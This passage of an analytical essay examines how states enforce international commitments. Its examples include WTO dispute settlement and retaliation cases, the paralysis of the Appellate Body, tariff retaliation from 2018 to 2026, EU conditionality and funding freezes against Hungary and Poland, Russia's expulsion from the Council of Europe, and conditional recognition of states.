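| 1 token | 4, and voters are bound | 40% | 75% | 100% |

When one student could impose the link, groups tried it early, but with little trade at stake, fewer than half of the 20 groups coordinated on red. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination broke down, the group either kept failing or returned to the ordinary game. Groups that needed a majority to impose the link started more slowly but then almost always succeeded. Groups that stayed in the ordinary game played red only 17 to 36 per cent of the time by the end.

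Barrett and Dannenberg also tried a majority vote that left the voters free to play black afterwards, and it worked no better than letting one student decide. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success requires both a majority and a binding commitment by that majority.

The students' choices can show that the threshold in the theory is a real obstacle for people who understand the payoffs, and that the voting rule helps them overcome it. But they can't show how often governments would choose to link, because the students were playing for roughly €10 to €22 each and had no exporters or voters to answer to.

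The experiment's design is a bigger limitation than its sample. In the linked game, trade between red and black players stopped automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to go through with the penalty after seeing who had played black. No player was bigger than the others, either. The experiment is good evidence that people will vote for a scheme of penalties, but it didn't test whether states will carry out penalties against a particular offender. The record of the World Trade Organization (WTO) offers evidence on that.

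### From complaint to retaliation

Governments have used the WTO's dispute procedure heavily. The trade association WITA (2026) counts 631 requests for consultations from 1995 to 2024. By comparison, the International Court of Justice opened 201 cases between 1947 and September 2025.

A dispute over meat labels shows every stage of the procedure. An American law required shops to state where cattle and pigs had been born, raised and slaughtered. To comply, meat packers had to keep imported animals separate, so many preferred to buy American ones.

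1. **Consultation.** Canada and Mexico requested talks with the United States in December 2008. A complainant must allow 60 days for these before asking for judges.
2. **Panel.** Members set up a panel in November 2009, and two years later it ruled that the labels broke trade rules.
3. **Appeal.** The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom heard each case. In June 2012 it upheld the finding that the labels discriminated against imported animals.
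4. **Time to comply.** The United States received until May 2013. It then issued new labelling rules, which Canada and Mexico considered worse. A second panel and a second appeal, which ended in May 2015, again went against the United States.
5. **Arbitration on the amount.** Arbitrators decided in December 2015 that the labels cost Canada about C$1.05 billion a year and Mexico $228 million, roughly a third of what each had claimed.
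6. **Suspension of concessions.** Canada and Mexico could now raise tariffs on American goods up to those amounts. They never had to, because Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork eleven days after the arbitrators' decision.

The threat worked, but it took seven years, and nobody repaid the Canadian and Mexican farmers for the sales they lost in the meantime. Vidigal (2022) explains in *Remedies and Compliance* that the loser of a WTO case must stop breaking the rule but owes nothing for past harm, and that the winner may retaliate only while the breach continues.

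This makes delay attractive. Suppose a government gains 10 a year from an illegal import quota, and the case against it takes four years. If it drops the quota on the day retaliation would start, it has gained 40 and lost nothing. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union (EU) prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush withdrew the tariffs that December, after they had protected American steelmakers for 21 months. The WTO's remedy fails the test from the two-country tariff example, in which a suspension deterred cheating only if it took away everything the cheat had gained before the suspension began.

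### How often members comply, and how often they retaliate

Most WTO complaints have not led to a panel report. By the end of 2024, 631 complaints had led to 376 panels and 297 panel reports, according to WITA. In publicity material from before the present crisis, the WTO put compliance with rulings at about 90 per cent and said that more than half of all complaints ended in a settlement without a panel.

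The organisation's own figure of 90 per cent counts governments that changed the offending measure, even if they took years, and covers only breaches that another government thought worth suing over. Zhou, in *Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, considers China's record of carrying out rulings impressive, but also describes temporary breaches that end once they have served their purpose and breaches that China later repeats.

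Retaliation is much rarer. Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, identifies 26 disputes in which the organisation authorised it, roughly one for every eleven panel reports. Winners seldom use the right. Vidigal argues that they want it as a threat, since raising tariffs does not in itself benefit them. The rarity of actual retaliation fits Downs and colleagues' point that an effective threat does not need to be carried out, but also the simpler explanation that many winners cannot afford to retaliate.

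Most authorised retaliation has been between rich economies. In 20 of the 28 disputes examined in a VoxEU analysis, both sides belonged to a "retaliation club" of Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States. These governments also tended to resist rulings against them, so their opponents had to ask for authorisation to retaliate.

Suing has a free-riding problem as well. When one exporter wins, the loser usually has to change its rule for everybody, so other exporters gain without paying lawyers. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) reviews research by Leslie Johns and Krzysztof Pelc that found this effect. Governments join one another's cases as third parties much less often than their trade interests would predict.

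Members often bring complaints against the most powerful among them. Comerma counts 327 complaints against four large powers up to September 2025, of which 165 were against the United States, 98 against the EU, 53 against China and 11 against Russia. Kucik, in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, puts the United States' loss rate as a defendant at 89 per cent, close to the average of 92 per cent for all members. What happens after a powerful state loses depends a great deal on which member won the case.

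### Ecuador and the banana dispute

In the 1990s the EU's import rules favoured bananas from former European colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, joined the WTO in 1996 and within weeks brought a complaint together with the United States, Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico. They won in 1997. The EU changed its rules, but not enough to satisfy the judges.

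In April 1999 the United States, which grows few bananas but is home to large banana companies, received the right to impose retaliation worth $191.4 million a year. It put duties of 100 per cent on European goods such as handbags and bed linen. Ecuador asked for $450 million, and in March 2000 the arbitrators granted it $201.6 million.

Ecuador struggled to find European imports to tax. Much of what it bought from Europe was machinery and supplies that its own farms and factories needed, and the country was in the middle of a financial collapse. No tariff it could impose would have troubled the EU. The arbitrators accepted this and allowed Ecuador to retaliate first against consumer goods and wholesale services, then make up the rest by withdrawing protection from European intellectual property.

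Ecuador never used its right to retaliate, though that right probably helped it obtain a separate agreement with the EU in April 2001. The EU promised to replace its quotas with a simple tariff by 2006, but then set the tariff at €176 a tonne while letting in a quantity of bananas from the former colonies free of duty. Ecuador sued and won again, and an agreement in December 2009 provided for the tariff to fall in stages to €114. Ecuador eventually got much of what it wanted, about fourteen years after its first complaint. However, American tariffs were hurting European exporters throughout the negotiations for the 2001 agreement, so the case is weak evidence that a small state can make a large one comply by itself.

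### Antigua and American gambling laws

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, built up an online betting industry whose customers were mostly American. American law barred the sites from taking those customers' bets. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization that the United States was breaking its 1994 promise to open its market for recreational services, and in 2005 the organization's Appellate Body agreed that the promise covered gambling. It accepted that a country may restrict gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign companies equally, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet.

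The United States changed nothing, and a second panel ruled against it in 2007. The United States then announced that it would withdraw its promise on gambling, which the rules allow if a country compensates the members affected. It offered the EU, Canada and Japan better access in other services but did not reach a settlement with Antigua.

Antigua claimed it was losing $3.44 billion a year, more than twice the size of its economy. The United States put the loss at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators settled on $21 million a year, because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting. At the time, the American economy produced that much in less than a minute. Like Ecuador, Antigua received permission to recover the amount by suspending intellectual property protections. Members formally authorised this in January 2013, but Antigua has not used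 the authorisation.

### Retaliating through intellectual property

A country that suspends its WTO duty to protect an offender's copyrights, patents and trademarks can let its own firms copy the offender's music, films or designs without paying. For example, an Ecuadorian factory could have copied a German record company's discs and kept the money that would otherwise have gone to Germany.

For a small country, allowing free copying is better than a tariff because it lowers the price of imports for its own people, while a tariff raises it. The country therefore gains from imposing the penalty, as the large economies in Nordhaus's climate club do from a modest tariff. Free copying also hurts record companies, film studios and drug makers, which know how to lobby their governments. Vidigal notes that the rules permit it only if retaliation in the same field would not be practicable or effective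 and the circumstances are serious enough.

Retaliation by copying has practical limits. Other countries must stop unlicensed copies at their borders, so the copier can sell only at home. Ecuador and Antigua are small markets. Someone must also measure the value of the copies to keep it within the authorised amount. Copying may also deter foreign investors. When Antigua planned a government website to sell American films and music, the United States warned that "government-authorized piracy" would harm investment and the chances of a settlement.

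Brazil made the same threat more effectively. It had won a case against American cotton subsidies, and in 2010 it published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs and proposed suspending patents and copyrights. The United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers but kept most of the subsidies. Brazil has a large consumer market and a drug industry able to copy patented medicines, and Antigua has neither.

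| Who won against whom | Subject | Authorised per year | Used? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States against EU (1999) | Beef treated with hormones | $116.8 million | Yes | The EU kept its ban and in 2009 opened a quota for other beef |
| Ecuador against EU (2000) | Bananas | $201.6 million | No | Agreements in 2001 and 2009 |
| EU against United States (2002) | Tax breaks for exporters | $4.04 billion | Yes, from March 2004 | Congress repealed them in October 2004 |
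| Antigua against United States (2007) | Online gambling | $21 million | No | No settlement |
| Brazil against United States (2009) | Cotton subsidies | $147.3 million, plus a variable sum | No | Payments, then a final settlement in 2014 |
| Canada against United States (2015) | Meat labels | C$1.05 billion | No | Congress repealed the beef and pork rules |

The large authorisations in the table changed American law, but Antigua's small one had no effect. The size of the sums could also explain why the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, but European voters cared far more about hormones in meat than American voters did about tax breaks for exporters. Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. No other member raised a tariff on Antigua's behalf, because WTO rules let only the winner of a case retaliate.

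### How the United States stopped appeals

The Appellate Body's members served four-year terms, and every WTO government had to agree to each appointment. The United States had complained for years that the judges were exceeding their powers, particularly in cases about American duties on goods sold below their normal value. The Obama administration blocked two reappointments, in 2011 and 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended. The remaining judge could not hear cases alone and left in 2020.

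Kucik's figures partly support the complaint. He found that the Appellate Body followed its own earlier rulings 77 per cent of the time and went beyond them 10 per cent of the time, although under the treaty a ruling binds only the parties to the dispute. But the American loss rate is not evidence that the judges singled out the United States.

The loss of the Appellate Body also damaged the stages that come after it. Members can't adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and without an adopted ruling there is no deadline for compliance, no arbitration and no right to retaliate. A government that loses can therefore stop the case by appealing to a court with no judges. Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, reports that losing governments have appealed most panel rulings "into the void" in this way.

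The United States has also appealed to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body while keeping it from functioning. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges for the 95th time. At the same meeting it appealed a ruling against tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, its 2022 law subsidising clean energy.

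In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members promise to let arbitrators decide appeals in their disputes with one another and to accept the result. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025. In 2022 arbitrators under the arrangement ruled largely for the EU in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips. According to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, Colombia has since told WTO members that it changed the duties, and the EU thanked it.

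Governments can also agree on an appeal for a single case. In June 2026 the EU and Indonesia settled the order of the remaining steps in Indonesia's challenge to European restrictions on palm oil. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), their agreement preserves Indonesia's right to seek countermeasures and allows arbitration in place of an appeal. These arrangements show that many states still want binding rulings even when they might lose. But they bind only the states that accept them, and the United States has stayed out.

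Since 2021, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate without the WTO's permission when it wins before a panel and the loser, having refused arbitration, appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. This restores the EU's threat of retaliation, but it does little for a country like Antigua, which struggled to use that threat even when every member had authorised it.

### The tariffs of 2018, 2025 and 2026

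American tariffs have tested whether states will retaliate when the procedure can't help them. In 2018 the United States put duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. China, the EU, Canada, Mexico and Turkey responded with their own duties without waiting for a ruling. Froese values this retaliation at about $24 billion. The EU chose products such as bourbon, blue jeans and motorcycles from Harley-Davidson, which is based in the home state of Paul Ryan, then the Republican Speaker of the House.

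Froese thinks the retaliators had learned from WTO disputes that a government needs something to trade away before it negotiates. He contrasts them with South Korea, which did not retaliate, accepted a limit on its steel exports in exchange for an exemption, and, he thinks, got a worse deal. One country is weak evidence that retaliation wins better terms, and South Korea was exempted within weeks, while the EU waited until the end of 2021 for a partial exemption. Turkey retaliated too, but the United States still doubled its tariffs on Turkish metal during a wider dispute.

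In 2022 panels ruled that the American steel and aluminium duties broke trade rules, and the United States appealed. In 2023 a panel ruled that China's retaliation had also broken them, and China appealed. None of these rulings has taken effect.

In April 2025, President Trump imposed a much broader tariff of 10 per cent on goods from almost every country and announced higher rates for many of them, including an additional 34 per cent for China. China matched the 34 per cent tariff and filed a WTO complaint on 8 April, as Export Compliance Daily reported. Canada also filed a complaint. Within days the United States had raised its rate on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had raised its rate on American goods to 125 per cent. In May they cut these rates to 30 and 10 per cent while they negotiated.

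Few others followed China in retaliating. Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs and dropped most of them within six months. The EU planned retaliation against about €93 billion of American goods, suspended it, and accepted a 15 per cent tariff on most of its exports in July. The WTO's monitoring report for the year to October 2025 noted that members had put more effort into negotiated solutions than into retaliation.

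The American order had threatened higher tariffs for any country that retaliated, and the exchange with China showed the threat was real. European governments also depended on American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine's defence. Each government had to decide alone whether to retaliate. Had the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and China all retaliated together, American exporters would have lost access to most of their foreign customers, but any one of them could get relief sooner by making a separate deal. This is the free-riding problem that Barrett and Dannenberg's majority rule solved for the students, who could bind themselves before anyone acted.

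Governments still brought complaints to the WTO, starting 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). Six complaints concerned the Trump administration's tariffs (*2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019*, 2026). Filing a complaint is an easy way to put a legal objection on record, but the United States can appeal any ruling that follows, so these cases are unlikely to change its tariffs.

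American judges had more effect. Importers and several US states sued, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency law behind the April tariffs did not authorise them. The administration replaced them with a general surcharge, initially 10 per cent, under a trade law that allows such a charge for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The ruling came from a domestic court that the government was bound to obey, and it concerned the president's powers rather than US promises to other countries.

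The United States has not changed its position on the Appellate Body since then. In April 2026 its representative told members that its "fundamental concerns" remained unaddressed, according to *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026). In May the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the members' dispute meetings said he intended to restart reform talks, according to *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026). On 23 June the United States blocked appointments for the 98th time, and MLex's account of the WTO's annual report shows that the Appellate Body still could not hear appeals in September. The proposal to fill the vacancies has 130 sponsors, about four-fifths of the membership. They have reintroduced it at meeting after meeting but have not collectively penalized the United States, the only member that refuses.

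## Does the condition still bind after membership or recognition is granted?

The United States can keep the WTO's Appellate Body empty partly because it is already a member. Applicants have much less freedom. China negotiated for fifteen years before it joined in 2001, and existing members used that time to win promises on tariffs, subsidies and foreign investment. Members have leverage over a government while they withhold a benefit, but they may lose that leverage once they grant it.

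Suppose membership of an organisation is worth 10 a year to a government. To join, the government must leave its judges alone, which loses it 2 a year because they sometimes rule against it. Before entry, it gives up 2 to gain 10. After entry, it receives the 10 whatever it does, so it gains 2 by interfering with the judges. A threat of expulsion will stop it only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the other members will carry it out. If their threat is instead to withhold a yearly payment worth 3, that chance has to be more than two in three.

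### How countries join the European Union

In June 1993, with former communist countries hoping to join, EU leaders agreed in Copenhagen on what became the Copenhagen criteria. A new member needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition within the EU. And it must be able to take on the duties of membership, which for the applicants of the 1990s meant adopting about 80,000 pages of EU law.

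When a country applies to join the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses it. Member governments must agree unanimously to make it a candidate and later to open negotiations. Officials then compare its laws with EU law, a step called screening. The negotiations cover 33 subjects in six clusters. The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts and basic rights, opens first and closes last. All members must approve the EU's position on each cluster and ratify the final treaty.

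Every member therefore has many chances to say no, including for reasons of its own. Hungary let Ukraine's first cluster go ahead only in June 2026 (Liboreiro, Bertuzzi and Zsiros, *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession, ending two-year deadlock*, 2026), around the time the two countries reached an agreement on minority rights. By 20 November, EU ambassadors had approved the screening of the last two clusters (UA.News, *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations*, 2026). Vetoes like this weaken the EU's leverage over a candidate, since a government has less reason to pass painful reforms if another country may block its entry anyway.

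### When conditions changed domestic law

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, drew on case studies from many policy areas and found that an "external incentives model" best explained how central and eastern European applicants adopted EU rules. In this model, a government adopts a rule when the EU's reward outweighs the domestic disadvantages of adopting it. The reward has more effect when it is large and comes soon, and when the government believes it will receive the reward if it reforms and not otherwise.

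The EU's membership condition worked in Slovakia only after an election brought in a government that could meet it without risking its hold on power. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of negotiations because Vladimír Mečiar's government was undermining democracy. Mečiar didn't change course, since he could have lost power by doing so. Voters removed him in 1998, and the next government quickly passed a minority language law and began talks in 2000.

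Kelley, in *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004), studied policy towards ethnic minorities in four Baltic and east European countries during the 1990s. She compared persuasion by international officials with conditionality, in which a country receives a benefit only if it meets stated requirements. Conditionality motivated most of the changes, but persuasion often guided them. One of the four countries, Latvia, had limited which Russian-speaking residents could apply for citizenship each year, and European officials had explained for years what was wrong with this. Latvia dropped the limits in 1998, after the EU had left it out of the first group of countries invited to membership talks, and voters confirmed the change in a referendum.

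Both studies cover countries where most politicians wanted to join, so they offer little evidence about governments that don't care for the reward. In a later paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier recalled that applicants had often adopted rules superficially, and that the two of them had expected implementation to stop or even reverse when conditionality weakened after entry.

*Why No Backsliding?* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches, 2010) used national statistics, expert interviews and opinion surveys, and found at most a slowdown in political reform among the EU's new members. That same year, Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary with two-thirds of the seats in parliament. His government wrote a new constitution without the opposition's support and forced older judges to retire. From 2015 a new Polish government took control of the country's constitutional court and then set up a chamber to discipline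 judges. Both countries continued to apply most of the EU's technical law, which the EU could enforce through its courts, but the EU had much weaker means of enforcing the democratic condition for membership set at Copenhagen.

### Suspending a member's vote

EU member states foresaw that conditions might stop working once the former communist countries had joined, so they added Article 7 to the EU's founding treaty in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. Four-fifths of the governments can declare that a member is at clear risk of seriously breaching the EU's values. To suspend a member's vote, the leaders of all the other members must first agree that it has seriously and persistently breached those values.

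The Commission began the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in September 2018. Hungary and Poland then promised to protect each other, which made unanimity impossible. Neither case passed the first stage. In terms of the numerical example, a government might value its vote highly, but the chance that the others would take it away was close to zero.

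The Commission closed the Polish case in May 2024, after a change of government. The Hungarian case was still open when the European Parliament debated it on 24 November 2026. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that Parliament should vote in December on ending it, which takes a two-thirds majority. The conservative group of Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, wants to end the case, while the socialists and greens think it is too early. Orbán's party belonged to the same conservative group until 2021, and Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist, accused the group of looking away for more than ten years. Enforcement among members depends partly on their party alliances.

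### Withholding money

Money has been easier to withhold. A 2020 regulation lets the Council, in which member governments vote, suspend EU payments when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. A weighted majority is enough, so one ally can't protect the offender. Hungary and Poland tried to stop the regulation by threatening to veto the EU's seven-year budget, but relented when the other governments promised to delay using the regulation.

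In December 2022 the Council withheld €6.3 billion from Hungary (eucrim, *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary*), which was 55 per cent of the money committed to three regional development programmes. It also barred new EU grants to the trusts that ran many Hungarian universities. The EU held back other money under separate rules. Portfolio's *Megszületett a várva várt döntés* (2026) and Ion's *Ungaria, la un pas să primească 10 miliarde de euro din PNRR* (2026) describe the position in autumn 2026.

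| Money withheld from Hungary | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| €6.3 billion, regional funds | Corruption and public procurement | €4.2 billion released in October 2026; Hungary could no longer recover the rest |
| €10.2 billion, regional funds | Independence of judges | Released in December 2023 |
| €10 billion, pandemic recovery fund | Corruption and the courts | In November 2026 the Commission found 126 of 127 conditions met |
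| €2.2 billion, regional funds | Academic freedom | Still frozen |

The Orbán government changed its rules on judges enough to recover the €10.2 billion. The Commission released the money one day before a summit at which Orbán could have vetoed accession talks with Ukraine, and he left the room while the others approved them. The Commission denied any connection, but the European Parliament sued it over the release. A member with a veto evidently has its own leverage. The government never satisfied the Council on corruption, although Hungary was losing money it could not get back.

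Magyar's party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2026. By October his government had amended more than 100 laws, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), and had joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. The Commission took two weeks to accept the measures.

Dobrev argues that freezing the money caused Orbán's defeat, because the system he had built collapsed soon after the payments stopped. That is possible, since Magyar campaigned on getting the money released. But Hungary also had the EU's highest inflation in 2023, and a government has many other reasons to lose after sixteen years in office, so one election isn't enough to separate these causes. The case resembles Slovakia's in 1998, in that the money did little to change the conduct of a government that would have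 lost power by complying. It gave the next government a deadline for reforms it already wanted.

In Poland, too, the money came after an election. The Commission had blocked €35 billion in recovery money over the treatment of judges, and little changed until Donald Tusk's coalition won in October 2023. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion based on his government's plans. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could still block the main laws, so much of the judicial reform stalled after the EU had given up its leverage. In *Hungary*, Wahl (2026) reports that the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele conclude that the EU should release money only when reformed laws are being applied.

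Others object that the EU is treating a friendly government too gently. Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026) reports that Patryk Jaki, a Polish member of the European Parliament, complained about Hungary's plan to cut short its president's term, saying the EU had frozen money over similar measures in Poland. Hungary's parliament passed the plan in July 2026, along with an age limit that ended the terms of four constitutional judges. The complaint has some substance, because in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for removing its data protection commissioner early. Magyar's supporters answer that Orbán had filled these posts with loyalists. However, if the EU forbids a hostile government to remove officials early but lets a friendly one do it, both governments have less reason to respect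 the condition.

The budget regulation also has gaps, because it covers only breaches that put EU money at risk and puts pressure mainly on countries that receive a lot of that money. European Parliament (2026) criticises the Commission for treating it as a last resort and says the Council could have suspended more than 55 per cent. Governments can also bargain the tool away. According to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026), an Italian minister demanded in September 2026 that the 2028–34 budget, which every member must agree to, contain no such conditions.

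### Court fines

The Court of Justice can fine a member that ignores its judgments or interim orders. In October 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until Poland suspended its disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. Poland closed the chamber in 2022 but replaced it with another body that critics also distrusted. By the time the fines ended in 2023, they had passed €500 million. In June 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum law. At that rate the fines had reached about €870 million by the 2026 election, and Hungary had kept its policy.

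Fines of this size don't make a government drop a policy its voters like. Governments can give way in smaller disputes. Three days before joining the EU in 2013, Croatia changed its law so that it would not have to extradite a former Yugoslav spy wanted in Germany for murder. The Commission threatened to withhold funds, and Croatia reversed the change within months. It lost little by doing so, because the law protected only a handful of people.

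In April 2026 the court found a breach of the EU's basic values as such for the first time, over a Hungarian law restricting what children could see about homosexuality and transgender people. Until then it had punished only breaches of particular EU laws. Wahl notes that the ruling applies only to "manifest and particularly serious breaches". It could matter a good deal, because the Commission can now bring a case about values to judges, and later seek fines, without the unanimous vote that stalled Article 7.

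### Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe

The EU has no power to expel a member, but the Council of Europe does. Russia joined the Council in 1996 while it was fighting in Chechnya, and members hoped membership would improve its conduct. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's vote. In 2017 Russia stopped paying its dues, about 7 per cent of the Council's budget, and in 2019 the assembly restored the delegation's rights although Russia still held Crimea.

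The Council of Europe suspended Russia the day after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its Committee of Ministers expelled Russia on 16 March, a day after Russia announced that it would leave. The process took three weeks, whereas the EU had spent years unable to get past the first stage of its Article 7 procedure against Hungary. The Council could act quickly because the decision needed only a two-thirds majority and few governments still hoped to influence Russia by keeping it as a member.

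The loss hurt people who had used the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against Council of Europe members. Anatoly Burdov had helped clean up after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and Russian officials failed to pay him compensation that Russian courts had awarded. In 2002 he won the European Court's first judgment against Russia. After he won again in 2009, Russia passed a law compensating people for such delays.

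Neither Russians nor Ukrainians harmed by Russian forces can take new abuses by Russia to the court, because its authority over Russia covers only events before 16 September 2022. About 17,000 complaints were pending when the Council expelled Russia, and the Russian parliament soon voted to ignore judgments issued after the expulsion. A group of Russian human rights defenders had warned against this outcome in 2018. Supporters of expulsion could reply that Russia was already ignoring the judgments that mattered most, and that keeping it would have made the Council's conditions meaningless. That is a strong reply when the state is waging a war of conquest, but expulsion still leaves someone in Burdov's position unable to bring a new case.

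### Recognition as a reward

States decide together who may join an organisation, but each decides for itself whether to recognise another state. In 1931 Japan seized Manchuria from China. The following January the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told both governments that the United States would not recognise any situation brought about by breaking the 1928 treaty that renounced war. The League of Nations endorsed this policy, known as the Stimson doctrine, and only a few states recognised Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan set up.

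Non-recognition didn't undo Japan's conquest of Manchuria, which Japan kept until it lost the Second World War. It is useful because states can maintain it for a long time with little effort. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. When the three became independent again in 1991, the United States treated them as states that had never legally ceased to exist.

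In December 1991, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, the European Community, the EU's forerunner, tried to use recognition to shape new states. It asked them to respect democracy, human rights and existing borders, protect minorities, accept disarmament commitments and settle disputes peacefully. A commission of judges led by Robert Badinter assessed the Yugoslav republics and found in January 1992 that Slovenia and Macedonia met the conditions, but that Croatia's protection of minorities was inadequate.

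Germany had already announced that it would recognise Croatia, and the Community recognised Slovenia and Croatia four days after the commission's findings. It left out Macedonia because Greece objected to the country's name. Croatia amended its minority law that May. In September 1995, after its army had retaken most of the land held by Serb rebels and up to 200,000 Serbs had fled, Croatia suspended the parts of the law that gave Serbs self-government.

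The prospect of EU membership later gave the same governments much more influence over Croatia. In March 2005 they postponed accession talks because Croatia was not helping to find Ante Gotovina, a general wanted by the UN war crimes tribunal. Talks opened in October, after the tribunal's prosecutor reported full cooperation, and Spanish police arrested Gotovina in December. The governments had already granted recognition in a single step, but Croatia's entry still depended on many decisions over several years.

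### Should recognition depend on justice?

The American philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that states should recognise a new state only if it meets minimum standards of justice. It must protect its people's basic human rights, respect those of people elsewhere, and not have been created by unjustly destroying a legitimate state. He reasons that recognition gives rulers powers, such as the right to sell the country's resources and to borrow in its name, so a state that recognises a murderous regime shares some responsibility for how the regime uses those powers. He also expects conditional recognition to give leaders a reason to behave better.

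Critics answer that states would apply the standards selectively, as the Community did with Macedonia. Many recognised governments would fail them too. Refusing recognition may also hurt the people the standards are meant to protect, who still need passports, trade and aid. Buchanan's argument about responsibility can hold even if a particular threat fails, because it doesn't depend on the regime changing. His argument about incentives does depend on that, and the cases of Kosovo and Afghanistan are discouraging.

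The United Nations governed Kosovo, then legally part of Serbia, from 1999. In 2002 its administrator, Michael Steiner, announced a policy of "standards before status". Kosovo would have to make progress in eight areas, including the rule of law and the safe return of Serbs who had fled, before anyone discussed independence. But nobody promised independence in return, since the Security Council was divided on it. In March 2004 riots by ethnic Albanians killed 19 people and drove about 4,000, mostly Serbs, from their homes. In 2005 the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide reviewed Kosovo for the UN. He concluded that it had met the standards very unevenly but that talks on its status should begin anyway, because delay was becoming dangerous. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the United States and most EU members soon recognised it.

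The Taliban, an Islamist movement, retook Afghanistan in August 2021. Other governments asked it to keep terrorists out, share power and respect women's rights, and for almost four years no state recognised it. The United States and European countries also froze about $9 billion of the central bank's reserves. The Taliban closed secondary schools to girls anyway and in December 2022 barred women from universities. These demands challenged central parts of its ideology, so complying would have meant giving up even more than it had for Mečiar or Orbán.

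Governments that wanted something from the Taliban have separately granted it parts of recognition. China accepted its ambassador in January 2024. In July 2025 Russia became the first state to recognise the Taliban government, without requiring it to reopen schools to girls. Russia wanted trade and help against Islamic State, which had claimed an attack that killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall. Any state can drop the condition in this way, and the first to do so is likely to get the best terms.

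### Which benefits can be staged or withdrawn

| Benefit | Can states grant it in stages? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU membership | Yes, before entry | Nobody |
| EU voting rights | No | A weighted majority, after all other members agree on the breach |
| EU funds | Yes | A weighted majority of governments |
| Council of Europe membership | Hardly | A two-thirds majority |
| Recognition of a state | Partly, through embassies, loans and membership of organisations | Each state for itself, but it rarely happens |
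| Recognition of a government | Partly, in the same ways | Each state for itself |

The 1933 Montevideo Convention, which binds many countries in the Americas, makes recognition of a state unconditional and irrevocable. Recognition of a government is easier to withdraw. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stopped recognizing the first Taliban government in September 2001, within two weeks of the attacks on the United States.

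The EU's experience suggests tying a condition to a benefit that a country receives repeatedly, such as yearly funds. Other members can then withhold part of it whenever the country breaks the condition and restore it when the country complies. The EU now pays some of this money before a country joins. Under its Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, governments receive grants and loans as they complete reforms, and Eunews (2026) reported that Albania was due a payment after carrying out 80 per cent of its programme. Paying in stages carries a risk, because a government that already has most of the benefits may lose interest in the last and hardest reforms.

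The voting rule matters as much as the benefit at stake. In the numerical example, a penalty of 3 works only if the government thinks it fairly likely, and a unanimity rule makes almost any penalty unlikely once two members protect each other. States would do best to settle the voting rule before they admit anyone who might become a target. The EU's members had that chance in 1997 but still insisted on unanimity, presumably because each thought it might be accused one day.

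Designers must also decide who bears the loss. Under the 2020 regulation, a government that loses EU money must keep paying the farmers, firms and others it owes, as DT Europe explains. But the ban on grants to university trusts shut Hungarian students out of the Erasmus+ exchange programme, and they may not be able to rejoin before spring 2027. Those students had no say in how their universities were run, and the government that set up the trusts left office before the ban ended.

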